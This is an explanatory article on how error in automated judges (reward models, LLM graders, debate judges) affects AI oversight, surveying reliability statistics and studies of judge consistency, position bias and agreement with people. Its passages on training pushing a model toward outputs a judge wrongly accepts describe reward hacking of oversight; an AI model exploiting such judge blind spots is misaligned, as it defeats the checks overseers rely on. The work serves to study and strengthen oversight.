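# How much error an automated judge can make before AI oversight fails

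## Judge error, how it is measured, and four schemes that rely on a judge

An automated judge is a model or program that scores, compares or accepts the output of another AI system. Developers use judges because training a modern model produces far more output than people could read, and some of it is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided. The judge may be a language model that grades answers, a smaller model trained to predict what people prefer, or a set of tests that runs a program and checks the result. All of these make mistakes, and there are three views of how much the mistakes matter. One is that random mistakes only slow training down. Another is that mistakes multiply once many judgments depend on each other. The third is that training pushes a model toward the outputs its judge always gets wrong, even if there are few of them.

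A judge can be accurate enough for one use but not for another. Suppose a judge marks short programs correct or incorrect and is right 90% of the time, on working and broken programs alike. A developer uses it to compare two models, and 60% of the first model's programs work against 50% of the second's. The judge passes 58% of the first model's programs (nine tenths of the 60% that work, plus one tenth of the 40% that don't) and 50% of the second's. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but with enough programs the better model still scores higher. If the developer instead uses the judge to pick out working programs from a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, most of its selections will be wrong. Out of 1,000 programs, the judge passes 9 of the 10 that work and 99 of the 990 that don't, so 11 in every 12 programs it passes are broken.

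### Where the verdict enters

In reward modelling, people compare pairs of outputs, and a developer trains a reward model to predict which output they will prefer. The usual version gives each output a score s and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). An output that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, which is the model under training, toward outputs with high scores. The reward model is the judge at this stage and scores every output the policy tries. Its errors can come from the comparisons, if people preferred answers that only sounded right, or from the fitting, if the policy produces outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data.

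In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares outputs in place of people. It receives two outputs, along with instructions or a list of principles, and picks one. Its picks can train a reward model, as human picks would, or serve directly as the reward. If they train a reward model, the language model's mistakes reach the policy through that reward model.

Many experiments on judge error use a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it as sampling a group of answers to one prompt, then scoring each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, so *Checking the Checkers* (2026) warns that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including answers it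 accepts by mistake.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two AI agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge who has seen the exchange then picks the winner. Each agent is trained to maximise its chance of winning. The judge in the original proposal is a person, though Irving and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the person's verdict could settle most debates. Debate is meant to leave the judge only something small to check. In one of the paper's examples, Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number. If her total is false, her count for one half of the range must be false too. Bob says which half, she splits it again, and so on until the judge has to test whether a single number is prime. If the judge gets that check wrong, Alice can win with a false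 total.

Amplification starts from a person who cannot answer a hard question but can break it into easier ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a design in which the person puts each subquestion to a copy of the current model and uses the subanswers to compose an answer to the original question. The model trains on these answers, improves a little, and then handles the next round's subquestions. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, so that most rounds can run without the person. The scheme has no explicit step for accepting outputs, but the person or model that combines the subanswers still has to judge them, and any undetected error becomes part of what the next model learns.

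### Random, persistent and shared error

Suppose a language model judges short programs that should return the median of a list of numbers. The first program is correct but convoluted, and the judge accepts it on seven of ten calls. The three rejections are random error, which varies from one call to the next on the same item. The second program crashes when the list is empty, but the judge accepts it on all ten calls. This is persistent error, because the judge never checks for empty lists and will accept any other program with the same fault. Two judges from other companies also accept the second program, which makes the error a shared one.

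Repeating the call helps only with the first program. If each call is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of eleven calls is right about 92% of the time. The judge accepts the program with the empty-list fault on all eleven calls. A panel of different judges can outvote a persistent error that only one of them makes, but not an error they share. A panel's effective votes are the number of independent judges that would provide the same information. If its members share many errors, the panel has fewer effective votes than members.

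Charles Spearman, the psychologist whose 1904 work began the theory of test reliability, made the same distinction, sorting measurement errors into "regular" and "accidental" ones. According to Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, Spearman held that his correction for error applied only to the accidental kind. Irving and colleagues make a related point about machine learning, that a model trained on labelled examples cannot go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors.

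Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, divides the unreliability of model judges into four layers: instability from run to run, biases such as favouring whichever response comes first, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and disagreement between judge models. Sensitivity to wording is hard to classify in the terms above, but it is best to count it as persistent. A judge that misses the empty list may catch it once the prompt mentions unusual inputs, but the mistake recurs on every call as long as the prompt stays the same.

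### Reliability in classical test theory

Psychologists built classical test theory to study examinations. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

T is the average score an item would get over endlessly many independent repetitions. E is whatever remains on a particular occasion. It averages zero and has no correlation with T, so the variances add up, var(X) = var(T) + var(E), and the reliability of the score is the share that belongs to T:

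reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Lewis (2018) starts from the squared correlation between observed scores (X) and true scores (T), which gives the same result. The covariance of X and T is var(T), so the squared correlation is var(T)² divided by var(X) × var(T), which simplifies to var(T)/var(X).

Suppose the judge now grades programs from 0 to 10. If the true scores in a batch have a variance of 4 and the judge's errors have a variance of 1, the reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

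The name "true score" is misleading, because T is only the average score this judge would give. If the judge always gives a 9 to programs that deserve a 3, their true score is 9. Suppose T is the sum of the program's real quality Q, with variance 1, and the judge's persistent error B, with variance 3, and that the two are uncorrelated. The variance of T is still 4 and the reliability is still 0.8, but quality accounts for only one fifth of the variance in the scores, and the correlation between score and quality is √0.2, or about 0.45. Validity is how well a score matches what it should measure. Reliability sets only an upper limit on validity, because the correlation with quality cannot exceed the square root of the reliability but can take any lower value.

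Reliability also depends on how much the true scores in a batch vary. If the same judge, still with an error variance of 1, scores programs whose true scores have a variance of only 0.25, reliability drops to 0.2. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated this dependence with 210 constructed science answers, each with a ten-point checklist and known correct marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the judge and gave usable verdicts on 180 of them. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a standard measure of a checklist's internal consistency, was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct marks, even though the correct marks contain no judging error. In simulations, Zhu then held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

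This is a problem for the common rule of thumb that a reliability above 0.7 is acceptable. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) follow this psychometric convention in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, and they take a low value as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that their coefficient, too, changes with the spread of the samples. The objection seems right, so a reliability of 0.7 means little without a description of what the judge was grading.

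How much does repetition buy? If a developer averages k calls on each item, T stays where it is and the variance of the error falls to var(E)/k. Set the variance of a single score at 1, so that var(T) = r and var(E) = 1 − r. The reliability of the average is then

r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If one call has a reliability of 0.5, four calls reach 0.8, nine reach 0.9 and nineteen reach 0.95. The formula also works for checklists, with points in place of calls. Zhu's ten points had an average correlation of 0.098 with one another, so the formula gives 0.98/1.88, which is the 0.52 above.

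The formula assumes that errors on different calls are independent, and the average approaches T. In the example with quality and persistent error, ten calls raise the reliability from 0.8 to 0.98, but the correlation with quality rises only from 0.45 to 0.49 and cannot exceed 0.5 with any number of calls. Truman Kelley raised a version of this problem in 1923. By Traub's account, Kelley disapproved of giving the same test twice to estimate its reliability, because errors carry over between two forms that are too alike. The same concern applies to calling a model judge twice with the same prompt, since the two calls are about as alike as two tests can be.

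Noise also weakens a score's correlation with everything else. Let a judge's score X and a person's score Y each have a true part and an error part. If the errors are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, but they do enlarge both variances. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives what Schmidt (1999) presents as the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

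If the true correlation is 0.8, the judge's reliability is 0.9 and the person's is 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.59. A developer who saw the 0.59 might well blame the judge, even though most of the loss comes from the person's lower reliability.

Spearman used the formula in reverse, dividing by the square root to recover the true correlation. Karl Pearson had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers, for mental traits as for physical ones, and Spearman corrected the figure for mental ability to 0.8. Pearson objected that the formula was plainly wrong because it could produce correlations above 1, which Spearman attributed to sampling error. Brown's objection matters more for judges. He argued that measurement errors are not really accidental. If the judge and the person both give extra marks for neat comments in a program, that shared error inflates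 the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further.

### Agreement beyond chance

Many judges give verdicts instead of scores, and then the simplest statistic is the share of items on which two raters agree. It misleads when one verdict is common. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Here is a less extreme case, with a judge and a person marking the same 100 programs:

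| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 programs. But two raters who accepted 92% and 90% of programs at random would both accept 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of them and both reject 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8%, for an agreement of 83.6%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement p_o gets from chance agreement p_e toward perfection:

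κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

If the two raters had each accepted half the programs and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 50% and κ would have been 0.76. In Yagubyan's comparison, two judge models agreed on 76% of items and κ was 0.51, which implies chance agreement of about 50%.

Balanced labels lower chance agreement, as the two cases above show. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a wide gap between raw agreement and κ on MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired chatbot answers, and attributed it to balanced labels, which they mistakenly say raise chance agreement. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

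Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above it is 0.27, the same as κ to two decimals. Alpha is useful when there are more than two raters, when some verdicts are missing, or when the verdicts are grades and a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Kishore (2026) notes in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that alpha handles only one source of variation at a time and does not divide the error among sources.

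### Dividing the error among its sources

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s, divides measurement error by source. The developer first lists the conditions that could acceptably vary, such as the judge model, the prompt wording and the occasion. Each judge model then rates every item with every prompt wording on every occasion, and a statistical model estimates how much of the variance in the ratings comes from the items, from each condition and from their interactions.

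In Kishore's worked example, three models rate 120 short texts under four wordings of one instruction, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The ratings are simulated, so they illustrate the method and do not measure any actual model.

| Source of variance | Share | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Texts differ | 67.5% | Real quality, plus any error that all models and prompts share |
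| Some models are harsher | 4.8% | Persistent, moves all of a model's scores together |
| Some prompts are harsher | 3.3% | Persistent, moves all scores under a prompt together |
| Harshness of a prompt depends on the model | 0.5% | Persistent, moves scores together |
| Models rank the texts differently | 9.5% | Persistent, peculiar to one model |
| Prompts rank the texts differently | 3.2% | Persistent, peculiar to one wording |
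| Model-and-prompt pairs rank the texts differently | 4.5% | Persistent, peculiar to one pair |
| Runs differ | 6.7% | Random, with whatever else is unexplained |

A developer who only repeated runs of one model under one prompt would get an alpha of about 0.93. This check detects only the error in the last row and counts anything that persists across runs as signal. When disagreement between models and between prompts also counts as error, the coefficient for ranking texts by a single rating falls to 0.74. Five runs of the same model and prompt raise it to 0.78, while four ratings, from two models under two prompts each, raise it to 0.88 and cost less. If the scores have to clear a fixed pass mark, differences in harshness also count as error, and the coefficient for a single rating is 0.67.

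These coefficients depend on what the developer wants to generalize to. With four prompts and three models, the coefficient is 0.93 if the three models stand in for any capable model and 0.98 if the developer cares only about those three, even though the ratings are the same. The choice of prompts matters in the same way. Kishore includes only wordings that leave the criteria unchanged, while *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a plain prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that imitates document retrieval as samples from one family. "Variance due to the prompt" therefore means something different in each.

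Kishore built a further problem into the simulation that the first row of the table does not show. All three models gave extra credit for length, 0.23 points for each standard deviation. Their averaged ratings still had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the simulated human raters, and no reliability or agreement statistic revealed the fault. It appeared only when Kishore checked the difference between the models' scores and the human scores against length.

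### True and false positive rates

Finding errors of that sort takes items whose right verdict the developer already knows. With those in hand, there are two rates to count. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Youden's index is the difference:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts bad outputs at the same rate as good ones has a J of 0 and is useless, and one that accepts bad outputs at a higher rate has a negative J. If we treat the person's verdicts in the table of 100 programs as correct, the judge's TPR is 85/90, or 0.94, and its FPR is 7/10, or 0.70, so its J is only 0.24, even though it agreed with the person on 88% of the programs. Zhu's judge accepted 99.9% of the checklist points that were present in an answer and 10.4% of those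 that were absent, so its J was about 0.90, even though its coefficient of internal consistency was a mediocre 0.52.

Unlike κ, J does not change with the proportion of good outputs, provided the TPR and FPR stay the same. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20 always has a J of 0.75, but its κ is 0.75 when half the programs are good, 0.68 when 90% are, and 0.22 when 99% are.

A judge can be highly reliable and have almost no J. Suppose a judge accepts programs with a tidy layout and rejects the rest, but flips its verdict at random on 1% of calls. Half the programs are correct, and 80% of the correct ones and 78% of the incorrect ones are tidy. Asked twice about the same program, this judge gives the same verdict 98% of the time, and the κ between its two sets of verdicts is 0.94. Its TPR is 0.794, its FPR is 0.774 and its J is 0.02. Norman and colleagues give a starker example, a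 judge that always picks the response in position A. Its verdicts would be perfectly repeatable, but its J would be zero if the better response were in position A half the time.

By contrast, a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, whose errors are all random, gives conflicting verdicts on 32% of repeated calls. On an even mix of programs, its test-retest κ is a poor 0.36. But a majority vote over eleven calls raises its J from 0.6 to about 0.98, while the same vote leaves the tidy-layout judge's J at 0.02.

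J also connects these statistics to training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the average advantage of good answers over bad ones under GRPO as J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is zero, the policy learns nothing from the verdicts, however consistent they are, and when J is negative, it learns to favor bad answers.

A single J for a whole batch can still hide errors concentrated in a few kinds of case. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. The judge of median programs might have a J of 0.9 overall but a J of zero on programs whose only possible fault is mishandling the empty list, because it accepts all of those, correct or faulty.

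## How consistent model judges are with themselves, with each other and with people

Several teams have measured how often model judges repeat their own verdicts. On MT-Bench alone, their values of Krippendorff's alpha range from 0.27 to 0.99, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the teams ran their judges.

### Asking the same judge again

The largest set of measurements comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judge models in March and April 2026. For 17 of them, the team repeated every judgment three to five times on two benchmarks. They used 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, with verdicts from human experts, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, in areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. The team set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to 0, where a model should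 take the most probable word every time. Alpha between a judge's own runs ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 on MT-Bench, with a mean of 0.94, and from 0.84 to 0.98 on JudgeBench, with a mean of 0.91.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) got much lower figures on MT-Bench in *Rating Roulette*. They ran three open models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of items.

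Part of the gap could come from how Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated alpha. They used a version that places a tie between the two possible winners, and they kept only the 761 items with at least two human ratings. But Qwen3's raw verdicts were also less consistent than those of Norman and colleagues' judges. A single Qwen3 run would match the majority of its three runs at most 87% of the time, even if two runs always agreed when all three didn't. The lowest comparable figure among Norman and colleagues' judges is 94%. The choice of models can't explain the whole gap either, because Llama 3.3 70B, a close successor to the least consistent judge in *Rating Roulette*, reached an alpha of 0.95 in Norman and colleagues' tests.

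Temperature is the most likely explanation. Yagubyan varied it on the same two judges and measured the flip rate, the share of trials in which a judge departs from its most common verdict on a task. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Reasoning may also contribute. Two of Haldar and Hockenmaier's models reason at length before they answer, which gives randomness more opportunities to change the verdict, while Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning.

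Consistency also depends on the task. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested their models on SummaC, a benchmark where the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. At the same temperature, alpha rose to 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen3.

A temperature of 0 makes a judge more repeatable, but it doesn't make it more accurate. The SummaC results show this in balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries:

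| Judge | One run with sampling | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Youden's index (J) is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so J is 0.59 for Qwen3's single runs and 0.18 for Llama's. The drop in the last column is no larger than the standard deviation between single runs, though Haldar and Hockenmaier describe it as a loss of performance. The gain from a majority vote is clearer. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of calls about some summary when sampling is on. With sampling off, it gives the same verdict every time, and on some summaries that verdict is wrong. The random error has become persistent error, which a vote can't remove. An alpha of 0.95 at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence that a judge makes few random errors at the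 temperature a developer uses.

### How many calls a stable verdict takes

To measure how quickly repeated calls settle, Yagubyan had two OpenAI models each compare two answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at a temperature of 1. The average flip rate was about 14%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. The flip rate averaged 2.9% on the 14 easiest tasks and 23.6% on the other 15.

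Yagubyan then drew random subsets of the 50 trials and checked how often the majority of a subset matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90% and 11 trials 95%. On the harder tasks it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%.

The figure of 11 trials depends heavily on the near ties. If every task had the average flip rate, three trials would recover the judge's usual verdict about 95% of the time. On a task with a flip rate of 46%, the highest for GPT-4o-mini, 11 trials recover it only about 60% of the time. Yagubyan deliberately paired good answers with good answers, so a developer whose pairs differ more in quality should need fewer trials. The experiment also measures agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

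### Comparisons and single scores

The same judges also scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The average gap between the two answers to a task was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet in direct comparisons each judge usually kept picking the same winner. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can produce an apparent winner even when the judge's preference is weak or nonexistent.

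The evidence for "nonexistent" is weak. Yagubyan tested whether one model's answers scored higher across all 29 tasks, not whether the two answers to a particular task differed. Repeated scores of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so with 50 scores per answer the standard error of a gap is 0.6 × √(2/50), or 0.12. GPT-4.1-mini's average gap is three times that. The judges probably did have small preferences, which a comparison brings out but a single score mostly hides. A single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so one score of 8 and one score of 9 don't establish that the judge prefers the second answer. A comparison doesn't show how large a preference is, and a consistent winner may be better by only a third of a point.

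### Changing the order or the wording

Norman and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers in each pair, which changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini changed the most verdicts, at 38%, followed by Qwen 3 8B at 37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 2%. Qwen 3 8B nevertheless had the highest test-retest alpha of all 17 judges on both benchmarks.

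An order effect is a persistent error if the developer always presents the answers in the same order. If the developer shuffles the order on each call, the effect behaves like random error and a vote can average it out. Order effects probably caused some of the flips Yagubyan measured, because the order was random across trials. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50% on one task. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small differences in how the provider's servers run the computation, but a judge that always chose the first answer would also split 50–50 if the order kept changing.

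Yagubyan also reports that answer A won the majority on 72% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Yagubyan calls this a preference for the first position, but acknowledges that it may partly reflect the judge's preference for its own writing, because GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers.

Wording has a similar effect. Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten tasks with each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases.

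Choi and colleagues made much smaller changes. They added typos, inserted line breaks or replaced a few words with synonyms, and gave the original and altered prompts to seven judges at temperature 0. They analysed the scores with item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the quality of an answer, θ, takes the place of ability, and each wording of the prompt takes the place of a question. The probability that an answer receives a score of at least k under wording p is

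P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_p(θ − b_pk)))

The parameter b_pk is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes more likely than not, and a_p sets how sharply the scores respond to quality. Since θ stays the same for all wordings, changes in the scores can be attributed to the prompt.

Choi and colleagues use the fitted model to measure each judge's prompt consistency across four wordings. For each wording, they group the answers by score and average the variance of θ within the groups, which is small if answers with the same score have similar quality. They then divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean and accept values up to 0.10. GPT-4o had a value of 0.05 when scoring the relevance of summaries, and GPT-4o-mini had a value of 0.92 when scoring their factual consistency. No judge met both this limit and the reliability threshold of 0.7 on every criterion.

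The measure detects wordings that make a judge sort answers more coarsely or more finely, but it can miss wordings that make the judge harsher or more lenient. If a synonym led a judge to raise every score by one point, for example, the groups would contain the same answers as before and the value would be zero, a perfect score.

Choi and colleagues recommend more detailed instructions, followed by a request for step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4o scored how natural a chatbot's replies were, detailed instructions cut the value from 0.28 to 0.10 and the reasoning request cut it to 0.01. For GPT-4o-mini, though, adding the reasoning request to the detailed instructions raised the value from 0.21 to 0.47, so a developer would have to test these changes on each judge.

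### Agreement with people and between judges

The same experiment shows that judges can be reliable without agreeing with people. When the judges scored images, their reliability under Choi and colleagues' model was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. When they scored text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found the same pattern in two small judges that run on a local computer. GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times with the same rubric.

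| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people, all answers | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Correlation with people, mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Average excess over human scores | 23 points | 10 points |

LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent with itself but agreed with people less. Its correlation with people on mathematics is based on only 60 answers, so the true value could plausibly be 0.25. Still, the answers and the human judges are unlikely to explain the low agreement. Qwen2.5-7B's judgments clearly correlated with people's on the same 60 answers, and the average correlation between pairs of the nine people was 0.97 across the full set. That is far higher than human agreement in the other studies here, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly bad.

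Tiwari's two judges correlated with each other at 0.53, more than either did with people, which suggests that they share some errors. Yagubyan's two judges reached different majority verdicts in seven cases, and in three of those one judge declared a tie while the other chose a winner. Each majority came from 50 trials, so random error explains little of this disagreement except on the closest tasks.

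People set a lower bar on chatbot answers than on GPT-2's. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared human raters with each other and with models on MT-Bench:

| Compared with people | Accuracy | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 82.7% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 66.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 0.24 |

Qwen3 is 11 points less accurate than people, but its alpha with people, 0.43, is close to the 0.48 that people reach with each other. Qwen3 agrees with itself at 0.56. By the attenuation formula, a judge that was as consistent as Qwen3 and valued exactly what people value would reach only about √(0.48 × 0.56), or 0.52. This is approximate because alpha isn't quite a correlation. Much of the distance between Qwen3's 0.43 and perfect agreement therefore comes from inconsistency in both Qwen3's judgments and people's.

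Human disagreement probably also explains why MT-Bench separates good judges from bad ones so poorly. In Norman and colleagues' tests of 21 judges, κ with the human labels ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer would learn little about how well a model judges correctness from its agreement with people's preferences.

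A model judge's agreement with people also depends on which people set the standard. Haldar and Hockenmaier examined SummEval, a benchmark where experts and crowd workers rate summaries. Experts agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.80 on factual consistency but only 0.40 on relevance. Crowd workers agreed with each other at about 0.5 on every criterion, but their agreement with experts never exceeded 0.25. On factual consistency, the best model's agreement with experts reached 0.73, making it a far better substitute for an expert than a crowd worker was.

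### Judging safety research

Research proposals are harder to judge because nobody can check the right answer when the judge has to decide. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions about safety problems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

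Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the researcher's preference on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure by taking a score for each proposal from another researcher, who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checking whether the same proposal came out ahead. The two scores often came from different people, who may use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

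With 92 pairs, the standard error of a model's score is about five points, so Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly different from chance. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

The human figure applies only to cases the filters selected. Researchers agreed on 53% of pairs of proposals written for the same question before discussion, and on 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among strongly confident judgments made after discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used few tokens and no web search. The schedule allowed 150 minutes of reading and discussion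 for every 15 proposals, which is ten minutes each. More time might improve both scores, and more computation did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort.

Some of the models' errors were persistent. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the probability a model assigned to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model matched the researchers on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals came from the same question. That is far worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

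### What repetition can and cannot reveal

Errors that survive repeated calls, swapped answers and reworded prompts look exactly like correct verdicts.

Norman and colleagues' JudgeBench results allow a rough estimate of how common such errors are. When swapping the order of the answers flips the verdict, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the correct answer comes first about half the time, these flips add half the flip rate to the judge's total error rate. Subtracting that amount leaves the share of pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders.

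| Judge | Runs that differ from its own majority | Verdicts that flip with the order | Verdicts that are wrong | Wrong in both orders (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.4% | 10.5% | 18.8% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.1% | 38.0% | 32.4% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.3% | 36.7% | 35.5% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 21% |

The estimate ignores ties and the few flips that random error causes. Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable judge in the table but also gives the most wrong verdicts. Swapping the answers exposes about half of its errors. For GPT-5.4 it exposes little more than a quarter, and a developer could find the rest only by comparing the verdicts with known correct answers.

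## The view that random errors only slow learning

A mistake that the judge repeats every time it is called on the same item can still do little harm in training, provided its mistakes follow no pattern across items. A learner sees many items, and wrong verdicts that fall on them at random push it in different directions and mostly cancel. On this view, a judge that is wrong 40% of the time can teach as much as a perfect one, but more slowly.

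### Labels that flip at random

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved an early version of this. The learner has to pick one of N candidate rules for sorting items into two classes. In the paper's example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers from past travellers whose luggage showed whether they were smuggling. If every label is right, the official can throw out any rule that a single example contradicts. After (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples, every remaining rule misclassifies at most a fraction ε of travellers, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidate rules, a maximum error of 20% and a confidence of 98%, the official needs 55 travellers.

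One wrong label can ruin this method, because it may eliminate the correct rule. Angluin and Laird instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose each label flips independently with probability h, which is below 1/2. A rule that errs on a share d of items disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

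d(1 − h) + (1 − d)h = h + d(1 − 2h)

The correct rule has a d of 0 and disagrees with a share h of the labels. A rule with an error of ε disagrees with h + ε(1 − 2h) of them. The correct rule still does best, but its lead has shrunk from ε to ε(1 − 2h). The random error in an observed rate falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the lead quadruples the data needed. In general the cost grows as 1/(1 − 2h)²:

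| Labels that flip (h) | Lead that remains (1 − 2h) | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

At a 50% error rate, the labels contain no information, so no amount of data is enough. Near that limit, even a better learning method needs much more data. In *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, Gentile and Helmbold (1998) showed that even with what they call the mildest kind of error, the information in each example shrinks with (1 − 2h)², where h is the error rate.

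The learner doesn't need to know h in advance. Every rule disagrees with at least a share h of the labels on average, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is an estimate of h. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can still be computationally intractable, even for simple kinds of rule, although Angluin and Laird give a fast method for one important class of logical formulas.

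### Unequal error rates

Most judges make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows for this by giving the two classes separate flip rates. A judge flips the labels of good items at a rate of 1 − TPR and those of bad items at a rate of FPR. The method requires the two rates to sum to less than 1, which is the same as requiring Youden's index J to be positive.

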